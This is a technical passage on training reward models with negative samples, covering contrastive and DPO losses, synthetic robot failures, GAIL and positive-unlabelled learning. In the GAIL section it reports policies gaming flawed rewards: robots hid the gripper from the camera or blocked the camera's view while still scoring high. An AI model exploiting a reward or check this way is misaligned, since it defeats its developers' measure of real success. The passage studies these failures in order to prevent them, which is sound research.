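Averaged over the data set, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the mean score gradient on the data minus the mean score gradient on the model's samples. Gradient ascent therefore raises the scores of real examples and lowers the scores of outputs to which the model currently assigns high probability. The two terms cancel when the model's samples match the data in every respect that its parameters can represent.

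With b and w at 0, the small scorer s = b + w·f gives A to D a probability of 0.25 each. The gradient for b is 1 − 1 = 0, because b raises all four scores equally. The gradient for w is the positive output's f minus the average f of all four outputs, or 1.0 − 0.575 = 0.425. The contrastive step therefore leaves b unchanged, whereas the positive-only step in the previous section raised it by 0.5.

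With only four candidates, maximum likelihood over them is the same as InfoNCE with the other three as negatives. Usually there are far too many outputs to list, so developers sample from the model instead. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, review the standard tool, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that eventually visits each output in proportion to its probability under the model, though this can take a long time. *Contrastive divergence*, which Hinton introduced in 2002, starts the walk at a real example and takes only a few steps, so the negatives stay close to the positives. Short walks bias the gradient, and Song and Kingma warn that the resulting model may not match the data. Short walks can also miss a region far from the data that wrongly has a high score. A variant continues the same walk from one training step to the next, which gives it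 time to reach such regions.

For text, a policy can supply the samples, as in adversarial training, where the policy and the scorer learn in turn.

### Limits of comparison

Contrastive losses constrain the scorer only on the outputs they compare. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, found that reward models that performed similarly on data like their training data could give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. The random seed used in pretraining the reward model strongly influenced the resulting policies. So although the loss ruled out a constant scorer, the preference data did not determine the scores for the policy's outputs, which mattered most.

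Training with a contrastive loss can also be slow to move away from a nearly constant scorer. In the pairwise step on A and B, w moved by 0.5 times the difference between their features. If the network's internal features for A and B are nearly the same, that difference is close to zero and training makes little progress, even though the loss is still 0.693. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* makes this argument for image encoders and calls their resistance to collapse "self-limiting". In its experiments, a small encoder trained with a contrastive loss reached 51.6% accuracy, and adding explicit regularisation raised this to 55.0%. The contrastive encoder did not collapse, and both figures come from one small setting, so they are stronger evidence that regularisation helps than that contrastive losses fail.

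#### Reward collapse across prompts

Ranking losses can fail in another way when training continues for long enough. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song et al., 2023) found that a reward model can give every prompt the same distribution of rewards. An open-ended request for a story should produce a range of rewards, while a factual question should produce high rewards for right answers and low ones for wrong answers. A ranking records only which answer is better, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

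Suppose people rank n answers to every prompt, and the scorer is flexible enough to choose each reward freely. The loss depends only on the ranks, so every prompt has the same n optimal rewards, up to a constant that can differ between prompts.

Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss can give surprisingly bad rewards when the rewards are bounded. Suppose that rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and that the labels rank A above B, B above C, and C above D, where A is the correct answer "408" and B is the wrong answer "398". The total loss over all six pairs is 2.76 if the rewards are evenly spaced, at 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The minimum is 2.64, at rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the wrong answer gets the same reward as the correct one. Lowering B's reward would reduce the loss on A and B, but it would increase the loss on B's pairs with C and D by more. With only A, B and C, the rewards with the lowest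 loss are 1, 0.5 and 0, whether B is nearly right or completely wrong.

Song and colleagues proposed preventing reward collapse by stopping training early or by changing the loss according to the type of prompt. Collapse requires a scorer to fit its training rankings almost perfectly, and the common practice of training for one pass makes that less likely. It's unclear how often current reward models fit their rankings that closely. Later work has focused more on a related problem in policies trained directly on preferences.

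### Falling chosen scores in direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy acts as an implicit scorer, with the score

s(x,y) = β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy's probability for the output, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β a scale. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores. The chosen answer is the positive and the rejected answer the negative.

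Shift invariance matters much more here than in an ordinary reward model, because lowering both scores makes the policy produce both answers less often. Suppose β = 1, and training lowers the probability of "408" from 0.20 to 0.02 and that of "398" from 0.10 to 0.001. The scores are then −2.3 and −4.6, and the loss has improved from 0.693 to 0.095. But the policy now produces the correct answer only a tenth as often, and the total probability of all outputs other than these two has risen from 70% to 98%.

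Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies that report it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the decline on both training and test data, and links it to pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers are similar.

The loss doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that others lose. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises a response's probability when that response wins more comparisons than the model predicts. A response that never appears in the data gets no preference signal.

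#### A 2025 analysis and its proposed fix

Lv and colleagues attribute the decline to the gradient. If π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the DPO loss is π₊/π₋ times as steep in π₋ as in π₊, which is 20 times in the example above. As π₋ approaches zero, training mainly lowers the probability of the rejected answer. This also lowers the probability of the chosen answer, because the two usually share many tokens.

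The ratio explains less than it seems to, because it comes from measuring the slopes in probabilities. In log-probabilities, the two slopes are equal and opposite, so the chosen answer's probability would rise if the network could adjust each answer separately. The essential part of the explanation is therefore that the two answers share the network's parameters. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) credits Yuan and colleagues with a proof that losses of this kind entangle the gradients of the two answers.

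Lv and colleagues propose a different loss, Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO). With u₊ and u₋ as the implicit scores of the chosen and rejected answers, it is

ln(1 + exp(−u₊)) + ½ ln(1 + exp(u₊)) + ½ ln(1 + exp(u₋)).

Each answer has its own terms in the MIO loss, so lowering both scores equally changes the loss. The loss's slope in u₊ is 1.5σ(u₊) − 1, which is zero at u₊ = ln 2. With β = 1, training therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability towards twice its value before training, from above or below. The slope in u₋ is always positive, so training keeps lowering the rejected answer's probability. If both scores are equal, the loss is at least 1.39, while separating them can bring it down to 0.95. Like cross-entropy, MIO fixes an absolute level for the scores.

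The researchers first compared DPO and MIO on a toy network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Once the rejected response had become very unlikely, DPO lowered the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses together, while MIO did not. They then trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 64,000 preference pairs. The implicit score of the chosen responses rose under MIO and fell under DPO.

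MIO had the best result on five of eight benchmarks. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 40.16, above DPO's 36.47 but below KTO's 41.75. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 24.83 against 24.80 on algebra problems. The result on chosen scores is convincing for this model, but the benchmark results are weak evidence that MIO trains better policies in general.

#### When the shared shift destroys the output

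Li and colleagues studied how far a shared shift can go by training policies to rank lists of responses, using the average log-probability per token as the score and no frozen reference model. Llama-2-7B, trained on lists of driving decisions, put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But when it generated text, almost every sample repeated the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed similarly.

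They traced the collapse to a shift in the network's internal state that was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. In the four collapsing runs they measured, this shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. Adding the same shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

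Standard DPO did not collapse in Li and colleagues' tests, even with three times the usual training. They attribute this to its loss no longer widening the gap between responses once the gap reaches a small value per token. For example, with β = 0.1 and responses of 200 tokens, DPO's loss falls to 0.0067 once the log-probability ratios differ by 50 nats, or 0.25 nats per token. A loss on the average log-probability with β = 1 needs a gap of 5 nats per token to fall that far. Penalising the shift and hiding it from the loss prevented collapse under the per-token loss in the four base models they tested. Adding a frozen reference model did not, so the reference model does not explain DPO's stability. Adding a term that rewarded the policy for making the chosen response likely did not prevent collapse either.

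A separate reward model cannot fail in quite this way, because it generates no text. If its scores for all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, this affects only comparisons between prompts and the numerical range of the scores, and a centring penalty can control the shift.

### Choosing by the data available

The choice of loss usually depends on the form of the labels. For complete rankings, the table also lists the Plackett-Luce loss, which Li and colleagues used. This loss applies the InfoNCE formula repeatedly, first to picking the best response, then to picking the best of the rest, and so on. A scorer that gives every response the same score has a loss of ln(n!) on a list of n responses, or 3.18 for a list of four.

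| Data available | Loss to start with | What remains undetermined or needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs labelled correct or incorrect | Cross-entropy | Whether the scorer separates answers within a prompt; whether the share of correct outputs matches use |
| Better and worse answers to the same prompt | Bradley-Terry | A constant for each prompt; the size of the gap on separable data |
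| The same pairs, when a fixed gap is enough | Hinge | A constant for each prompt; any difference beyond the margin |
| One correct output and several wrong ones for the same prompt | InfoNCE | A constant for each prompt; the effect of how often each negative occurs |
| Complete rankings of several answers | Plackett-Luce | A constant for each prompt; how much better one answer is than the next |
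| Preference pairs, and no need for a separate scorer | DPO, while tracking the probability of chosen answers | Whether both probabilities fall, and which outputs gain |
| Correct outputs only | None of these until negatives are available | Everything the scorer should reject |

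## Making negative samples when the data are nearly all successes

Robotics teams often have few examples of failure. Many train on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all of which show a robot successfully following its instructions. Most robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so the people who collect demonstrations tend to throw failed attempts away. Recording failures on purpose takes robot time and can damage the hardware, whereas a language model can produce thousands of wrong answers in minutes.

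Developers can instead turn successes into negative samples by playing part of a video backwards, pairing the video with a different instruction, or ending it early.

### Rewinding a video

Zhang and colleagues use rewinding to train ReWiND, their robot reward model that predicts progress as t/T. They play a demonstration up to frame i, then add the preceding k frames in reverse order, picking i and k at random. If the robot has just grasped a cup at frame i, the rewound video looks as if it then dropped the cup.

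The loss on a rewound video is

Σₜ₌₁ⁱ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ₌₁ᵏ (R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T)²,

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the frames, z is the instruction and R is the predicted progress given the frames so far. The first sum covers the part that plays forwards and the second covers the part that plays backwards. Training adds this to the loss on ordinary videos and on videos with the wrong instruction.

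For example, if T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. This penalises a clock, the scorer that only counts frames. The ninth frame has a target of 0.9 in the original video and 0.3 in the rewound one. If a clock is trained on both equally often, its best prediction for that frame is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.09 each time. A scorer that uses the images can fit both videos, because each image has the same target whether the video plays forwards or backwards.

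A rewound video contains only images from the original successful video, so it never shows failures such as a spilled drink or the wrong object in the gripper.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. Each task had two failed attempts, two near-successes and two successes, and they measured how well the scores ranked the three groups, with 1 for a perfect ranking. ReWiND reached 0.82, but only 0.56 without rewinding. Giving every frame a positional code, which makes counting frames easy, raised the correlation between score and time on unseen successful demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85. It also lowered the ranking result to 0.71, as one would expect if the scorer relied more on elapsed time.

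Leaving out the demonstrations from the test environment lowered the ranking score much more, to 0.18, even though training still used rewound videos of other robots. That change removed positives as well as negatives, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

ReWiND's rewards also helped train policies. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while a rival reward model, trained to give later frames higher scores, raised it from 8% to 10%. A person also signalled each success during this training, so the policy did not rely on ReWiND alone. But in simulation, training on the success signal alone left the success rate near zero, compared with 79% with ReWiND.

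### Changing the instruction

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to watch a whole video and grade its final state from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small but insufficient change, 3 good progress with a major requirement missing, 4 one minor requirement missing, and 5 every requirement met. Every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment starts with a grade of 5.

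To get lower grades from the same videos, they write instructions that the robot doesn't carry out. For example, a video of the robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove gets a 1 for the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", but partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper.

GPT-5 mini describes the scene and the robot's actions from one frame per second of video. It then plans a different failure for each grade from 1 to 4, and Qwen3, a small language model, writes an instruction for each failure. Finally, GPT-5 mini checks the set. If the grades are inconsistent, it rejects the set and the process starts again.

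A scorer can't fit these data from the video alone. If one video appears with five instructions, one for each grade, a scorer that ignores the instruction does best by always giving a 3, which is off by 1.2 grades on average. Pairing the same video with different instructions is the same remedy as using "408" as a negative for 20 × 20.

### Ending the video early

Lee and colleagues also keep the original instruction and cut each successful video short at several fixed fractions of its length. For example, a clip that ends with the pepper in the air above the pot deserves a low or middling grade. GPT-5 mini again checks whether each grade fits. These clips add failures in which the robot handles the right object correctly but doesn't finish the task.

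For any one video, though, a longer clip never gets a lower grade, so clips don't teach a scorer to lower its grade when the robot undoes its work. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, ran the 4B RoboReward model on successively longer portions of real attempts. The model detected only 4.4% of the steps in which the robot lost progress. This is partly because it has only five grades, and its grade stayed the same on about three quarters of all steps. Lee and colleagues built the model to grade finished attempts, and it does this much better. Full successes were about twice as common in the tenth of attempts it graded highest as they would be in a random selection.

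### Corrupted solutions and answers to another prompt

Developers of language scorers can alter successes in similar ways. For example, in the worked solution "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", a developer can change 68 to 58 and redo the addition to get 398, which is output B from the multiplication example. The developer knows which step is wrong, so this negative can also train a process reward model. If the developer changed only the last number, the solution would end with "340 + 68 = 398", and a scorer could reject it by checking that one sum. Developers can also cut a solution off after its second step, just as they would clip a video.

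Pairing a prompt with the answer to another prompt takes even less work. A batch of 32 prompts with one correct answer each contains 32 × 31 = 992 mismatched pairs. Most are easy to reject, such as a request for a poem paired with an essay on multiplication. The developer can get harder ones by swapping answers between similar prompts. For example, 391, the answer to 17 × 23, looks about as plausible for 17 × 24 as 398 does. Keeping 408, the correct answer to 17 × 24, and changing the prompt to 17 × 25 corresponds to RoboReward's changed instructions.

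### How much the synthetic negatives helped RoboReward

Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on three mixtures of data. All three included RoboArena, a set of real attempts by robot policies, both successes and failures, that people had scored. The table gives the mean absolute error in grades. The overall figure weights 23 subsets of the benchmark equally, including RoboArena. In the last two rows, the final column is derived from the other two.

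| Training | Overall error | RoboArena | Average of the other 22 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 1.032 | 0.929 | 1.036 |
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Without clips | 1.075 | 0.813 | 1.087 |
| Without any synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 | 1.480 |

Tuning without synthetic negatives was much worse than no tuning. The large pretrained model showed the same drift as the small scorer discussed earlier. In that mixture, every video from Open X-Embodiment had a grade of 5, so the model saw only positive examples for most kinds of robot. If the five grades were equally common in the benchmark, a scorer that always answered 5 would have an error of 2.0, and one that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The model's error of 1.48 suggests that it had moved a long way towards always answering 5 but had not fully collapsed. This is an inference, because mean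 absolute error doesn't show whether the grades were too high or too low.

Real failures from RoboArena did not prevent the damage elsewhere. They all came from one robot platform, and the model apparently did not apply what it learned from them to other robots. The mixture with changed instructions but no clips also did slightly worse than the base model.

On RoboArena itself, the synthetic negatives made almost no difference (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). So there is no sign that they help with real failures once a model has trained on some from the same source. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on synthetic negatives alone, which would have shown how well these prepare a scorer for real failures.

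The benchmark also favours the full mixture because, outside RoboArena, most of the benchmark's negatives come from the same pipeline as the training negatives. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from training on this kind of negative. One human annotator checked each example, with GPT-5 mini's explanation in view, and discarded it if the grade was wrong. This makes the grades more trustworthy without making the failures more natural. The benchmark may also favour GPT-5 mini, which came second of 22 models, with an error of 0.691 against 0.665 for the 8B RoboReward model. GPT-5 mini had checked the examples before people saw them, so the benchmark contains few cases where it disagreed with the grade.

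### Training real robots with RoboReward

Lee and colleagues then used the 8B model as the reward for a real robot arm on two tasks not in its training data. They compared it with a person's verdicts and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
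|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly the better of the two models. Gemini Robotics-ER made some obvious errors, such as giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 to one that opened it. The gap between RoboReward and the human reward is less certain, because their success rates of 50% and 75% represent only 10 and 15 successes in 20 trials.

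The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of negatives, since it included no policy trained with a version of RoboReward that lacked them. An effect is plausible, though, because across three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy trained with it.

### Random and hard negatives

A *random negative* is a negative sample that the developer picks without considering how closely it resembles a correct output. Answers to unrelated prompts are the usual example. They take almost no effort to produce, are rarely correct by accident, and are enough to stop a scorer from giving everything the same score.

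A scorer soon learns to reject videos paired with unrelated instructions. These negatives then add little to training, because contrastive losses give little weight to pairs that the scorer already separates well. ReWiND's ablation is the closest thing here to a direct comparison. Without rewinding, the only negatives left were videos with unrelated instructions, and the score for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The test used only six videos per task.

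Hard negatives can't replace random ones, because they don't include outputs that are unlike any correct answer, such as an empty output. A sensible mixture uses random negatives for breadth and hard ones to teach the distinctions that matter in use.

Searching for hard negatives is risky when the candidates are unlabelled, and the risk grows as the scorer improves. Suppose 2% of sampled answers to a prompt are correct, and a developer samples 50 and uses the highest-scoring one as a negative. The sample will contain at least one correct answer about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A good scorer will rank a correct answer first in those cases, so most of the "negatives" will be correct answers. If the developer chose at random, only 2% would be.

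### False negative samples

Each transformation can produce false negatives in its own way:

- **Rewinding.** A robot puts a cup on a plate and then withdraws its arm. If the rewound part covers only the withdrawal, the cup stays on the plate while the target falls.
- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot also fulfils "pick up the pepper".
- **Clipping.** A cut after the cup reaches the plate leaves a completed task.
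- **Corrupting a solution.** Swapping two numbers in a sum changes the text but leaves the answer correct.
- **Answers to another prompt.** "408" is also the answer to 12 × 34. With yes-or-no questions, if both answers are equally common, half of all swapped answers are correct.

Lee and colleagues guard against several of these. Their planning prompt rules out instructions that are easier than the original, that follow from it, or that the starting scene already satisfies. The graded scale also limits the harm from a wrong label. A video that deserves a 5 but gets a 4 is off by only one grade, whereas a mistaken yes-or-no label would be completely wrong.

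In ReWiND's simulated data, which has 20 tasks with five demonstrations each, a developer who drew mismatched videos at random would get a false negative about 4% of the time, because 4 of the 99 other videos show the same task. Excluding videos with the same instruction text would remove these, but it is not enough for larger collections, which often describe one task in several ways. The part of Open X-Embodiment that Zhang and colleagues used has about 59,000 different instructions, and "close the door" and "shut the door" would count as two tasks.

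A few false negatives that are all of one kind can do more harm than a larger number spread randomly across correct outputs. Suppose a scorer trains with cross-entropy on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and 10% of the negatives are really correct. If these are a random sample of correct outputs, the best probability for a correct output falls from 1 to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and correct outputs still rank above wrong ones. But if they are all of one kind that never appears among the positives, such as answers written out as "four hundred and eight", the best probability for that kind is 0.

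Stricter filtering has a drawback too. Lee and colleagues discard examples that their checks flag as ambiguous or inconsistent. This reduces the number of false negatives, but it probably also removes some of the cases closest to the line between success and failure, which are the most useful for training a scorer.

### Learning how the negatives were made

A scorer can also reject negatives by detecting the transformation that produced them instead of the failure. Liang and colleagues point out that each method trains the scorer to make a different distinction. Rewinding, for example, trains it to give backward playback a lower score, but a video of a robot dropping an object runs forwards. The next table lists, for each method, a possible cue the scorer could exploit and a kind of real failure that the method leaves out.

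| Method | Possible giveaway | Failure it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding | Motion that runs backwards | A dropped object that rolls away |
| Changed instruction | Wording typical of a language model | An object in the wrong place under the original instruction |
| Clipping | A short video that ends in mid-movement | An attempt that runs to full length and fails |
| Corrupted solution | One odd number in otherwise polished text | A wrong method carried out without slips |
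| Answer to another prompt | A change of topic | A wrong answer on the right topic |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argue that this shouldn't matter because such videos never occur in use. That is a fair reply to the worry that ReWiND would misjudge impossible videos. It doesn't address the risk that a scorer might rely on impossible motion to recognise setbacks, and so miss real ones.

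Developers can check whether a cue gives away the negative samples by training a small model on that cue alone. For changed instructions, the small model would read the instruction without the video. If it predicts the grade better than chance, the main scorer can use the same shortcut. Developers can fix this by treating the positives the same way. Lee and colleagues pass the original instructions through Qwen3 to correct spelling and grammar. Because Qwen3 also writes the new instructions, this partly removes the difference in wording. For negatives made by cutting videos short, a developer could also cut some successful videos after the task is complete and keep their grade of 5. Then neither a short video nor an abrupt ending would predict failure.

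Developers can make more realistic failures by disturbing the robot's motion in a simulator, which then computes the physical result. Some instead generate failed attempts with a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. Liang and colleagues consider both kinds of failure closer to physical errors than edited successes are, but warn that a scorer can still learn to recognise the artefacts of the disturbance.

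### Real failures

In *Position* (ICML 2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that synthetic negatives are not enough and that robotics needs recordings of real bad behaviour. They compared three reward models with human judgements on 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six attempts. The models were ReWiND, which they retrained on Open X-Embodiment; GVL, which prompts a general model (here GPT-5) to score shuffled frames; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model tuned to predict progress. They did not test RoboReward.

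The models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs of attempts as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring. It was 52 to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models also rewarded obvious failures. In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, but it knocked the lid into the bowl. All three models gave it high rewards. In another, a robot pouring nuts spilled some outside the plate, while the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising.

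The percentages may understate how well the models judged individual frames. Tian and colleagues scored each attempt by adding up the scores of all its frames, which favours slower attempts. If progress rises steadily to 1, a success that takes 10 frames has a total of 5.5, and one that takes 20 frames has a total of 10.5. The examples of rising scores during a failure don't depend on these totals.

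#### Putting failures in the prompt

The second half of the paper tests whether examples of failure help. Tian and colleagues used GVL because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining it. They tried three kinds of information:

- **Text only.** A language model summarised the common failures on each task from the comments of RoboArena's human evaluators. This brought little or no improvement.
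- **Text and real failure videos.** Accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, where failures are easy to see. It did not help on the hardest tasks.
- **Text, videos and a score for each frame.** Accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

Nobody had labelled the individual frames, so the researchers had to construct those scores. They had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts in the same order as people had. They used the worse attempt's scores as the example in the prompt. In one case, a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper partway through, and GVL's scores fell sharply at that moment only with this version of the prompt.

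The results support the claim that real failures carry information that a written description doesn't. They give weaker support to the claim that real failures work better than synthetic ones, because no version of the prompt contained synthetic failures. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may not carry over to tasks whose failures nobody has recorded. Pouring and tool use make up only 77 of the 723 tasks.

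#### Objections and sources of failures

One objection that Tian and colleagues discuss is that video lacks information a scorer needs, such as force and touch. They reply that people judged these same attempts well from video. Another is that developers should measure a reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures. But with only positive data, it is very hard to estimate how often a scorer accepts bad outputs, because there are no bad outputs to count. A third is that explicit rules should replace learned rewards. Tian and colleagues consider rules a useful complement but note that rules have been hard to extend to the full variety of the real world.

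Nobody has to cause accidents to follow their main recommendation, because laboratories and companies could keep the failures they already produce during testing and normal operation instead of discarding them. Some collections now exist, such as RoboMIND, which has about 5,000 failures from robots under human control, with a cause for each. When failures are too dangerous or rare to record, simulation can supply them, or methods such as Dream2Reward can use a predicted successful step as the point of comparison instead.

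A scorer trained on real failures may still miss some kinds. VLAC-Cut, whose training data included failures, setbacks and recoveries, was the best at detecting lost progress among the specialised models that Liang and colleagues tested with a single camera. Yet it missed most cases in which a robot completed part of a task and later undid it. Liang and colleagues suggest labelling failures by cause, such as a drop or a wrong destination, and measuring detection separately for each cause.

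## Using the policy's own outputs as negative samples

A policy in training constantly produces outputs, and early on most of them are wrong. Developers who have only good examples can use these outputs as negative samples. They don't have to design failures, and the negatives are the same outputs the scorer will judge once its score becomes the reward.

The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy, for prompts that have a reference answer.
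2. Train the scorer to rate the reference answers above those samples.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to raise its score.
4. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

The likelihood gradient also uses samples from the current model as negatives. In 2016, Ho and Ermon turned the loop into a method for imitating experts called *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). As Xu and Denil describe it, GAIL's discriminator, a classifier, gives each state a value D between 0 (policy) and 1 (expert), and the policy's reward is −ln(1 − D). The reward is therefore 0.01 at D = 0.01, 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 4.6 at D = 0.99.

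Training reaches equilibrium when the discriminator D can't distinguish the policy's outputs from the expert's, so it scores every input 0.5. A constant score can therefore mean either that the policy now matches the expert or that the discriminator has collapsed.

### When the scorer learns the source

Once the policy is good, many of the "negatives" are correct. This lowers the scores of correct answers without changing the ranking, as with the randomly spread false negatives in the previous section. Even if 90% of the policy's answers to 17 × 24 are "408", the best possible scorer gives "408" a probability of 1/1.9 (about 0.53) and wrong answers a probability of 0.

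The main problem arises when the references and the policy's outputs also differ in something other than correctness. If the policy begins every output with "Sure!" and no reference does, a scorer can reach zero loss by detecting that word. It then gives A a score near 1 and everything the policy writes a score near 0, including output E, "Sure! The answer is 408", which is correct. This is the opposite of what positive-only training produces, but it also leaves the policy without a training signal, as in the earlier case of robot recordings that differ in lighting.

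The advantage of such a shortcut grows as the policy improves. When the policy is right 10% of the time, a scorer that checks only correctness has an average loss of 0.17 nats. When the policy is right 90% of the time, that loss rises to 0.66, barely below the 0.693 of a scorer that gives every response the same score. A scorer that checks for "Sure!" has a loss of 0 in both cases.

Sometimes the loop corrects this. If a few samples omit "Sure!", they score higher, so the policy learns to drop the word and the scorer has to rely on another difference. But a policy can't change the lighting in a robot's recordings, and it can't fix a scorer that has memorised the reference examples.

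Xu and Denil observed something like memorisation in a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes, but its scores for other, equally good demonstrations by the same expert fell as training went on. This version of GAIL already used random crops, colour changes and noise in the images to slow the overfitting, and without them the policy never learned the task.

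### Treating the policy's outputs as unlabelled

Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the policy's outputs as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, rather than as negatives. This makes the problem a case of *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples.

Let η be the fraction of the policy's outputs that are correct. Let P be the reference examples, U the policy's outputs, and N the wrong outputs within U, which nobody has identified. R¹ is the average loss on a set when every example in it has the label "correct", and R⁰ is the average loss when every example has the label "wrong". If the policy's correct outputs resemble the references, the loss on the mixture is

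R⁰(U) = η R⁰(P) + (1 − η) R⁰(N).

Rearranging gives the part that ordinary training would need labelled negatives to compute:

(1 − η) R⁰(N) = R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P).

The full loss for a classifier, η R¹(P) + (1 − η) R⁰(N), therefore becomes

η R¹(P) + R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P),

which contains no labelled negatives. A constant scorer has the same loss here as with full labels. At η = 0.3 the best constant has a loss of 0.611 nats, and a scorer that separates right from wrong can get close to 0.

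For example, suppose η = 0.3, R⁰(U) = 0.40 and R⁰(P) = 1.2. The correct outputs in the mixture account for 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 of the 0.40, which leaves 0.04 for the wrong ones. Plain GAIL would minimise the whole 0.40, mostly by lowering the scores of correct outputs.

The subtraction can go wrong with a flexible network. If the scorer memorises the references and becomes more confident about them, R⁰(P) might rise to 1.5 while R⁰(U) stays at 0.40. The estimate for the wrong outputs is then 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, which is impossible for an average loss. Nothing stops it from falling further, so training can keep "improving" the loss by memorising. The *non-negative estimator*, which Xu and Denil take from Kiryo and colleagues (2017), puts a floor under that part:

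η R¹(P) + max(−β, R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P)).

The constant β ≥ 0 allows some slack for noise in small batches. With β = 0, the impossible value of −0.05 counts as 0, so lowering the scores of policy outputs further has no benefit.

The floor removes the incentive to reject every policy output, but a scorer can still do so. When β = 0, a scorer that checks only for "Sure!" still has a loss near 0, and so does one that checks the arithmetic. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the loss only encourages the scorer to accept some share of the unlabelled outputs. Which ones it accepts depends on what the network learns most easily.

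In their experiments, the reward came from camera images, with 50 expert demonstrations for lifting and 200 for stacking one cube on another. The non-negative version nearly matched the expert at lifting. At stacking, it fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin. Its discriminator accepted all the held-out demonstrations and rejected almost all the held-out failures. The non-negative version also kept its advantage over GAIL when the demonstrations contained distractor objects with different shapes from those in the robot's scene, which a discriminator could use to tell the two apart.

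The main weakness is that the developer has to supply η. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Low values made the discriminator call everything a failure and high values made it call everything a success, so a bad guess brings back one of the two constant scorers. The true share of successes also rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed. They chose it by trying several values and measuring how well each one worked, which required tasks with a known reward. A developer with only good examples would not have that reward.

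#### Marking where a reward model is reliable

Xu and Denil also apply the method to errors in unseen regions. They start with a reward model r trained on states with known rewards. These states are the positives, because r's error on them is small and easy to check. The unlabelled set is the robot's own experience, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar states. They then train a classifier D on the two sets, and the policy receives r where D is above 0.5 and 0 elsewhere.

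In the multiplication example, such a gate could catch the empty output D, which the scorer with an error in an unseen region rated 0.99. The gate works only if rewards are never negative. If an ordinary reward could be −3, training would push the policy toward unfamiliar states, where the gate sets the reward to 0.

Without the gate, policies found such regions. In the lifting task, the robot moved its gripper out of the camera's view and still got a high reward after dropping the object. In the stacking task, it blocked the camera's view of every object. The gated reward dropped in both cases, and the gated policies did about as well at lifting as policies trained on the true reward. A gate trained with the robot's experience as plain negatives rejected so much that it underestimated the reward. Another baseline took the lowest prediction of several reward models. This helped at first in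 a walking task, but performance then deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states the policy had reached.

### A pairwise critic that can declare a tie

The loop is useful for language models mainly because reference answers are plentiful in fields where nobody can write a checker. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model to be both policy and scorer. They call the scorer a critic and the method Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO).

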